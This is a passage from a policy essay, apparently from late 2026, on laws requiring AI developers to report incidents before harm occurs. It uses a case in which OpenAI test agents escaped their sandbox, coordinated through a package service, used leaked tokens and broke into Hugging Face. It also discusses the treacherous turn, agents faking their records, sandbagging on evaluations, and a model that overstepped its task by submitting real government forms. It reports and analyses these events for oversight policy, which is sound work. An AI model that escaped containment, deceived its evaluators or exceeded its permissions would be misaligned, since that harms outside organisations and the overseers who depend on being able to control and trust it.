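A report on 29 May could have achieved far more. The most useful response would have been to cut the test environment off from the package service, as OpenAI did on 20 July. Somebody could also have warned Hugging Face that agents had already used leaked Hugging Face access tokens in May. The company might then have searched for other leaked credentials and cancelled them before July. But it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the tokens at that point.

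Triggers that depend on a company's view of the risk can also fail when the company misjudges that risk. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. Staff who saw no need to stop the test were unlikely to conclude that it had revealed a greater danger of mass casualties, so they probably would not have reported it.

A legal duty to report might still have changed how OpenAI handled the signs. The team that noticed the activity in May would have had a reason to tell the company's lawyers, and the lawyers would have had a reason to question the security leaders. By OpenAI's account, those leaders did not grasp what was happening. This is plausible, but it can't be checked from the public record. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it" remains an open question.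 It is also impossible to know whether a state agency would have understood the report or had anyone available to act on it.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. But if the estimate is roughly right, better monitoring inside the company could have done as much good as a report to the state on 8 July.

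### Disclosure without a duty

The public knows all this even though California did not require OpenAI to disclose it. OpenAI's 38-page technical report times the main events to the minute, while the law would have required only a short statement to a state office. On this evidence, someone might reasonably conclude that voluntary disclosure works better than a legal duty.

But OpenAI had unusual reasons to be open. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server, so it might well have traced the agents without OpenAI's help. Fortune (2026) reported that after the disclosure, AI executives demanded more details and OpenAI promised a technical report. There was no victim to announce the signs from May and June, and OpenAI did not describe them publicly until August.

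The incidents that came to light afterwards also count against relying on companies' goodwill. Anthropic and Meta did not disclose that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems until after OpenAI's announcement. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a takeover of a German website in May that OpenAI had not disclosed. California's law did not cover any of these events either.

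The sequence shows that one well-publicised disclosure can prompt others, and that beforehand the public had no good way to tell how common such failures were. It doesn't prove that the companies were hiding their cases, since some may have discovered them only when they went looking after July.

### The legal aftermath

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also asked for stronger security rules throughout a model's development.

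OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's suggestion that new requirements would also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That may be true, but it has little bearing on whether the proposal is good.

A more important limitation of the wording OpenAI suggested is its focus on third parties. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" means that the definition doesn't depend on completed harm, and it would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. But on 27 June and 5 July, OpenAI's staff had found an attack on OpenAI's own systems, so the definition might have missed the two clearest signs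 before the break-in.

OpenAI made the request in the last days of the California legislature's session, and it was unclear whether a change could pass in time. In September, Mission Local still described the reporting rules as those of the 2025 law.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the break-in, Mission Local reported. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

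## Whether a smaller AI disaster would come first, and be heeded

The main reply to the argument from timing is that small AI failures will come before large ones. An agent might injure a few people, its developer would report the injuries under a harm-based duty, and the government would act before anything worse happened.

A limited AI failure can help prevent a catastrophe only if it comes first, people recognise what it is a sign of, and they change what they do. Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, drew estimates from two readers. Thomas Larsen put the chance of such a warning shot below 10%, but thought that if one came, there was about an 80% chance that people would put more resources into safety and develop AI more cautiously. Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%, but gave safety advocates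 a 50% chance of having a good plan ready and a 35% chance of having the influence to get it carried out. Multiplying each reader's estimates gives less than 8% for Larsen and about 13% for Lifland. These results are fairly close, although Larsen mainly doubted that a warning shot would come and Lifland mainly doubted that safety advocates could make use of one.

### The idea of a warning shot

AI safety writers doubted early on that people would learn the right lesson from small accidents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a future in which a driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. That belief would be dangerous if a system were capable enough to hide its goals.

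Later writers were more hopeful. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a warning shot as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", in which an AI openly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that such an event could make it politically possible to pass rules that governments would otherwise reject as speculative.

The technology researcher Mario Herger took a harsher view in 2021, predicting that people would prioritise AI safety only after an "AI Pearl Harbor" that killed thousands or cost hundreds of billions of euros (quoted in Cuthbertson, 2025, *It's going to take a catastrophic event*). If Herger is right, the reply to the timing argument fails, because the first failure that people heeded would already be a catastrophe under the state laws.

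### Whether a limited failure would come first

One reason to expect small failures first is the way companies build AI. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers retrain and replace models often. A model with unwanted aims may expect to lose them in the next round of training, which gives it a reason to act before it is ready. Its abilities are also likely to be uneven, so it might be an excellent hacker but badly misjudge its chances of getting away with it. (A model that was confident of passing its aims on to its successor might wait instead.)

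Companies also run many AI systems at once, and a catastrophe comes without warning only if every dangerous one holds back until then. Suppose 200 dangerous systems each have a 2% chance of acting too early. The chance that all of them wait is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, if they decide independently, but 98% if they are copies of one model and always decide alike.

Accident statistics from other industries partially support this view. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied the costs of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents. Most were small, but Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. After 1979 the costs roughly followed a power law, in which the chance that an accident costs more than k times some starting amount is k^−α, with α between 0.5 and 0.6.

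If AI accidents followed the same pattern from $20 million upwards, the first would have a roughly 10% to 14% chance (50^−0.6 to 50^−0.5) of passing California's $1 billion threshold, which is 50 times higher. So the first accident would probably fall below the threshold, but the risk that it wouldn't is about as high as the 10% in the earlier model. With an α of 1.5, that risk would be 0.3%. Nobody knows the right value of α for AI, or whether AI accidents follow a power law at all.

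The best-known argument on the other side is Bostrom's "treacherous turn", also from *Superintelligence*. A weak AI with unwanted aims behaves well because it understands that people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. People come to trust it and give it more freedom. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it acts on its real aims, and people see no smaller failure before the catastrophe.

This requires the AI to have aims that extend beyond its current task, know that revealing them would make them harder to achieve, hide them reliably, and judge correctly when it can win. A system that is only beginning to deceive people would probably do it badly, and they might catch it. OpenAI's agents behaved this way in July, when they faked some of their own records in small tests and attacked a company for information they did not need.

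But people may not have long to catch clumsy deception. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model write out reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Catching clumsy deception also does not rule out skilled deception that people have missed.

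Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, accept that a weaker AI might cause a disaster first. But they claim that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. They add that danger need not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. That is plausible for an attempt to take control of the world, where partial success may amount to failure, but less so for hacking, where a moderately capable agent can do moderate damage.

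Misuse by people could also succeed at full scale the first time. A pathogen spreads by itself, so the first successful release of an engineered one might start a pandemic. But attackers often fail before they succeed. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

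In hacking, limited failures are therefore very likely to come before a disaster, and some have already happened. It is much less certain that a system able to hide its aims would have a limited failure first. The Monterrey case also shows a gap in the reply to the timing argument. The small failure came first but harmed nobody, so a duty to report only harmful failures would not have produced a report.

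### Whether people would recognise it

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people would not agree on what the warning signs meant. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such systems could cause human extinction.

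The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students answer a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm so they won't seem panicky, and are reassured when everyone else looks calm too.

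A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. It does this even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because every sign would be open to argument. Experts close to a breakthrough often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped build an aeroplane two years later. Even an impressive result can be explained away. Part of what people learned when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 was that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

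This prediction has held up well for milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks people once proposed as signs of AGI. AI has since managed them all without producing wide agreement that AGI was close.

Several people replying to Yudkowsky suggested choosing the alarm in advance. One reader on LessWrong said that people leave a building when the fire alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood, and that institutions could train themselves to respond to a fairly arbitrary signal. Another suggested asking AI researchers what would alarm them, so that they would have a stated position to live up to. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", developments that would have to come before AGI. A critic replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that this works only if there is ample time between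 these developments and AGI.

The essay is about predicting when AGI will arrive, and recognising an accident is easier than predicting a distant date. After July 2026, no one seriously disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but people disagreed about what the break-in was a warning of.

Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, called the hack the kind of warning shot that safety advocates had long worried about. But dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source AI for defence, and Nvidia argued the incident showed why defenders needed models they could run themselves. Hugging Face said it detected the intrusion only by using a Chinese model with freely available weights, after a closed model refused to help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to test all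 models above a certain level of capability before release. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thought the real lesson was that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

It can be hard to tell that AI was involved even when the harm is enormous. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) points out that scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. If someone used AI to help design a pathogen, the pathogen itself might show no sign of it. The AI company might not have kept the conversations, and the attacker could have spread the work over several accounts and models. A duty to report only after harm occurs would fail even after a pandemic, because the company would not know it had anything to report.

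Repetition makes warning signs even harder to recognize. Yudkowsky and Soares note that models have already lied and tried to escape, but mostly in contrived tests and only some of the time. They expect each slightly more serious attempt to seem like nothing new, much as O-ring damage came to seem normal to shuttle engineers.

### Whether a shock changes what people do

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect lawmaking. He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible greater harm. The harm must be concentrated in a place or a community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. By this definition, an event can be a focusing event without hurting anyone.

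The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a good example of a shock that led to legislation. Congress had argued for years about who should pay for oil spills. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. But some kinds of disaster change policy more than others. In Birkland's account, earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policies for reducing future damage, because scientists and engineers had organised around them and had proposals ready.

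A shock can also push policy in an unhelpful direction. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the budget of the US National Science Foundation tripled by 1959, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but the satellite prompted them to speed up their own research. An AI accident blamed on a foreign rival could have the same effect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the September 11 attacks, to which the US government responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq. That government was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some US officials had already wanted to overthrow it.

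Soares treated Covid-19 as a test of whether governments heed warnings. Some biologists do "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more contagious or deadly. After a pandemic that killed millions, Soares argued, it should have been easy to ban the riskiest of this work, because it involved few researchers and little money. Advocates tried to get a ban and achieved almost nothing. He expected governments to do worse on AI, which has vastly more money behind it and whose danger is harder to demonstrate.

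Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, replied that Covid was only one example, and that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Others mentioned preparations for the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the programme that secured Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, which are useful counterexamples because governments acted before any disaster. Kaj Sotala's reply was less encouraging. He recalled research suggesting that governments find it easy to ban things that nobody much wants, such as human cloning, but many people want AI.

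In one respect, Covid is a poor test of whether a smaller AI disaster would be heeded. Nobody has established that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, so a ban on risky research would have addressed only a possible cause. OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. A reporting duty also burdens an industry much less than a ban does, so a shock too weak to produce a ban might still produce a reporting law.

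Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind, because they mainly hoped a warning shot would change how AI companies behaved. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July and asked California for a stronger law, which is some evidence for their view. Both steps were voluntary, though, and the company could reverse them.

### What had changed by December 2026

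On 28 July, after the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 4 September the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called the break-in "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify.

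Later that month Amodei called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the break-in. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links the alarm in September to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade.

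Congress moved quickly at first. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and allowed the government to block the release of unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including the state reporting duties.

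Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". On 29 September they reported that bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "These are our warning shots," Hobbhahn testified to senators the next day. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." At the same hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if America did.

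Even Hugging Face, the victim of the cyberattack, was not pressing for broad new rules. Its chief executive had called in August for a law on disclosing hacks by AI agents, but by mid-September he thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably sufficient to govern AI (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack*).

President Donald Trump's statements about AI changed several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

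Amodei set out a more detailed plan that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

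Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had three serious bills before it by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

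None of the three bills had become law. The auditor deadline had not yet arrived, and the lawsuits against OpenAI were at an early stage. Legal duties to report AI incidents still came mainly from state and European rules written before the break-in.

This doesn't show that the warning failed, because Congress took 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and it had been less than five months since OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in drew both parties' attention without hurting anyone, which is evidence against Herger's view that only a catastrophe would. But that attention did not quickly lead to a law, and supporters of harm-based reporting need the law to change before the larger failure happens.

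### What a reporting duty could add

A duty to report AI failures before anyone is harmed can reveal small failures, such as an attack stopped by changing a password, if a company bound by the duty knows about them. It cannot make a small failure come before a large one. It would do little against a perfectly executed treacherous turn, because the developer would have seen nothing to report, but it could help if the AI made clumsy attempts first.

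The clearest benefit of a legal duty to report is that it helps people recognise a warning. An engineer who sees an agent leave its sandbox while colleagues carry on working is in much the same position as the student in the smoky room. If the law lists the escape as reportable, the engineer can raise it without claiming that a disaster is coming. The list works a little like a fire alarm, since people agreed on the signal beforehand. This benefit largely disappears if the law also requires the company to decide whether the escape raised the risk of catastrophe, because staff must then argue about how dangerous it was.

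An official who receives reports from several companies may also see a pattern that no single company could. At the Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers do not know the full scale of AI agent incidents because companies may never report many of them publicly. If companies had to report incidents to the government, officials could learn about them, but others might not. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office is due to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. A confidential report about OpenAI's agents in June might have warned a few officials in Sacramento without helping Hugging Face prepare.

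A confidential report also misses part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the public does not learn of it when officials do. Publishing every report would fix that, but people who read about harmless escapes in a monthly bulletin might come to assume that escapes in general are harmless. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists suddenness among the conditions for an effective warning, since people get used to gradual changes.

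Officials who know about a warning may still do nothing, as the NRC did after Davis-Besse. Reports can give those who want to act time to work out a proposal before the public becomes alarmed, as earthquake scientists and engineers had done. In September 2026, senators lost their best chance to pass a bill before the elections while they were still negotiating its basic terms and no text was public.

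## Wording and enforcing a trigger that comes before harm

Legislators who want reports before anyone gets hurt have to define the danger clearly enough that engineers can follow the law and courts can enforce it. One objection is that an increase in risk, unlike a death that a coroner can certify, is a matter of opinion, and a state cannot fairly fine a company for holding the wrong opinion. Governor Hochul raised a similar objection when she complained that New York's first version lacked specificity.

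Harm-based triggers can be just as vague. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" gives developers no measurable threshold. To apply the clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to go through every relevant obligation in EU law and work out what data would reveal a breach. They contrast this with the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which use figures such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. A theft of model weights is easier to recognise than a breach of fundamental rights, even though the theft comes before any injury. So vagueness depends more on drafting than on whether the trigger comes before or after harm.

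A drafter can list observable events that must be reported, require the company to judge the risk, or make reporting depend on whether the government would learn something from the event.

### A list of observable events

A short list might have four items: someone steals model weights, an agent leaves its test environment, an agent enters an outside system without permission, or a model disables a safeguard. The legislature decides in advance that these events are worth reporting, so staff only have to decide whether one has happened, and they can often tell from the logs.

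Public health already works this way for a few diseases. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS. The country does not first have to estimate whether the case will start an epidemic.

Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for a framework that sorts AI incidents by whether they need an international response. The framework uses eight criteria to classify each incident as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Three kinds of event go straight to escalation, whether or not they cause harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. Gomez and colleagues think direct escalation makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the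 resulting harm. Drafters still have to judge the risk, but they do so once for a whole class of events, so a company does not have to do it during an emergency.

They tried the framework on ten cases. It escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they class as a near miss. So even a framework with explicit pre-harm triggers can miss events of the kind it was built to catch. The test is fairly weak evidence either way, because the framework's designers chose the cases and worked through them on paper.

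A company could fail to report a listed event in good faith because it isn't sure where the boundary lies. In May, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a package service that they had permission to use. An engineer could honestly say that those agents had not left their sandbox. A company acting in bad faith could define the test environment as its entire network, or give its agents such broad permissions that nothing they did was unauthorised.

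Requiring developers to write down the boundary and the permissions before each test would solve much of this problem. Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, recommend something close to this in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which is voluntary. It recommends that developers give agents instructions stating the task's scope and limits and, where possible, restrict agents to an approved list of network addresses. An outsider could later compare the instructions and the list with what the agent did.

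A list can also miss events that nobody thought of. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. If the model had permission to browse the web, its actions may not have matched any of the four items on the list, because it did not steal, break into or disable anything.

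The federal agencies' definition would cover the visa applications more easily. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition applies whether or not the agent affects anyone outside the company, and the policies can be "explicit or implicit". But deciding what counts as "significant" or "implicit" requires some of the judgement that a list is meant to remove. A law could list a few events that are always reportable and add a broader clause for the rest.

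Some events matter only in large numbers. An agent might try a blocked network connection dozens of times a day, and no single attempt would be worth reporting. For continuing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. The same idea would work for blocked connections. If attempts usually stay below 50 a day and suddenly reach 500, something has probably changed in the model or its task.

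### A judgement of risk

Under California's category for deceptive models, the company must instead decide whether an event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", using its own evidence and its own view of how dangerous its models are. This standard has some advantages over a list, since it can cover failures that no legislator imagined and leaves out harmless events that happen to match a description.

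It is also the easiest wording to evade. Staff who have seen many harmless escapes may sincerely believe that another one does not raise the risk, much as the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. A company that wants to avoid reporting can have a lawyer state in a memo that the risk has not risen. Since nobody has measured the risk, a prosecutor would have trouble proving the lawyer wrong.

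Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection. If a company has to report only once it has concluded that the risk rose, it must first settle the question that the report is supposed to help people answer. To judge how worrying the July break-in was, Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those on public models, and how much work it took to stop them. A government requires reports partly to get such answers. Some of the evidence may also be at other companies, which the developer cannot question.

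A company that must report only events that probably raised the risk can apply that test perfectly and still report nothing. Suppose 100 events look the same on the day staff discover them, and a full investigation would show that five revealed a serious danger. The company would give each event a 5% chance of being serious and file no reports, so the government would miss all five.

Some cybersecurity rules set a lower threshold. The EU's NIS2 directive, already in force, covers incidents "capable of causing" serious disruption. A definition in US federal law, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, includes an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" an information system, as well as violations of security policies.

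"Capable of causing" would suit the 100 events better, because a company would only have to identify a believable path to harm, not estimate how likely the harm is. If a thief copies an administrator's password, the theft is capable of causing serious disruption even if the thief never logs in. But almost any weakness is capable of causing harm if enough other things go wrong. A company could report every software flaw, or could report very little on the ground that its other defences would have held. The wording allows either, so a regulator would have to give examples of what it expects.

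The reference to security policies gives a regulator something more definite to check, namely whether a company's written policy forbade the action. It also gives companies a reason to write permissive policies.

### A test of informativeness

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on which information is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. Their candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even without harm. Deception would also be enough to require a report, but events involving neither deception nor loss of control could still require one.

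An invented example shows how an event can change a belief. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's sandbox is weak. A weak sandbox lets an agent escape in half of all tests, and a strong one in 1%. An agent then escapes in the next test. The chance that the sandbox is weak and the agent escapes is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The chance that it is strong and the agent escapes is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The official should now think the chance that the sandbox is weak is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%.

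The official has learned a great deal from that first escape. A second would raise the probability to more than 99%, and a third would hardly change it. An informativeness test would therefore let a company stop reporting routine repeats. Arnold and Llerena count this as an advantage, and they expect some events to become less important to report once people understand them. But this works only while circumstances stay the same. An escape by a much more capable model may reveal something new even if its log looks like the last one.

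If a law left this test to the company, its staff would have to guess what officials already knew, and could easily be wrong. A dishonest company could say that it had expected the event, and the more pessimistic it claimed to be about its own safeguards, the less it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to write and revise the detailed rules. The agency would then decide what counts as informative, and it could publish its decisions as a list. Companies would know what to report, although the list would always be somewhat behind the technology.

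Ortega (2025) proposes another way to decide what counts as a surprise. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. If such a person then used the model to break into a test server, the developer would have to report it, even if the break-in did no damage.

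This is easier to enforce than a general test of informativeness, because an official can compare the event with something the developer wrote earlier. But the developer still chooses the words and could make claims so modest that almost nothing would weaken them, so someone outside the company would have to review the case before the model's release. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have missed the July break-in, which happened during an internal test. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

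### Five events under three wordings

The table applies each wording to five invented events. The list is the four-item one, the judgement of risk uses California's phrase about catastrophic risk, and the test of informativeness is Arnold and Llerena's.

| Event | List of events | Judgement of risk | Test of informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a model's weights but has not used them | Report | Depends on who has them and what the model can do | Report, because security failed |
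| An agent leaves its test environment and stops there | Report | Probably no report | Report the first time; perhaps not after many similar cases |
| The same agent enters another firm's server | Report | Arguable | Report |
| A monitor raises a false alarm | No report | No report | No report, unless it reveals a fault in the monitor |
| A model misleads its testers | No report, unless it also disables a safeguard | Depends on what it was hiding | Report if the behaviour or the hidden ability is new |

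A company relying on its own judgement of risk would have no clear duty to report any of the five. In the case of the stolen weights, the company may not know who took them, so it cannot say how much the risk has risen. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the July break-in met California's test, even though the agents had entered another company's servers.

The list covers deception poorly. Suppose a model deliberately fails a test of whether it can help people make a biological weapon. It has not left the sandbox or touched a safeguard, yet its developer may now release it with weaker protections than it needs. Legislators could add deception to the list, but it is harder to observe than a network connection. The log would contain only wrong answers, so testers would need other evidence that the model knew the right ones. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is also hard to define if the definition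 depends on what a model intends.

The false alarm is easy to classify only because it is already labeled false in the table. Staff may need a week to learn that an alarm is false. If the deadline comes first, the company should be able to file a short notice and correct it later. A law that treated a mistaken notice as an admission would encourage companies to wait until they were certain.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

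A bill in the US House of Representatives uses parts of all these approaches. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, two days before OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to their own agents. Moran wanted the government to have the information to "act quickly" when a highly capable system goes wrong, PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

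The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers it covers. Those developers would have to report seven kinds of activity:

- a model's apparent attempts to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- access to or theft of model weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or a model's own attempt to move them outside a testing environment
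- capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
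- a near miss involving any of these that would have posed a serious risk
- anything else relating to serious harm that the department adds by regulation

None of these categories requires an injury, and three do not require anything to go wrong. Under those three, a developer would have to report a dangerous ability once it knew about it, much as the July 2025 draft of California's law would have required. They still depend partly on a judgement of risk, since the ability must be one that could pose a serious danger or have serious implications.

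The bill's near-miss category covers an event only if something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as luck or another company's action. The AI Incident Database makes a similar distinction. If the developer's monitor stops a theft of weights just in time, the event is not a near miss under the bill, but it may still count as an attempted theft.

The bill would cover all five events in the table except the false alarm. It exempts behaviour that comes solely from a test designed to produce it, but only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in public use. If a model misled its testers in an ordinary test, that behaviour would not be exempt.

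A developer would have seven days to report after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of these things has happened, and less if there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The first report need only include what the developer knows at the time, with further details to follow. This largely answers Arnold and Llerena's objection about the order of events, at least for the categories that describe a model's behaviour.

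Under this deadline, OpenAI's report on what its staff found on 27 June would have been due by 4 July, a week before its agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI might have replied that hacking was expected in a hacking test, but ExploitGym tested whether agents could exploit particular software flaws, and these agents were getting into OpenAI's own network. The bill could not have applied so soon after its introduction, and a report on 4 July would have helped only if somebody had read it and acted within a week.

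The Commerce Department would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or continuing danger, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. It could demand records, summon witnesses and impose penalties of up to $2 million for each violation. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a developer that filed 30 days late could owe up to $60 million.

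The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists it only as introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that by 17 September no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Moran's bill does not appear to be one of the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December, because those would all let a regulator block dangerous models and his contains no such power.

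But the idea has supporters in both parties. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democratic representative's office described in July, would give developers 72 hours to report four kinds of incident. Three of the four do not require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

### How a regulator learns of a missing report

A company that fails to report a death runs a fair risk of exposure, because there is a body, a family and perhaps a lawsuit. If an agent leaves its sandbox but causes no harm, only a few engineers may know. To enforce a pre-harm trigger, a regulator therefore depends on records, auditors, those engineers and any outside organisation the agent reached.

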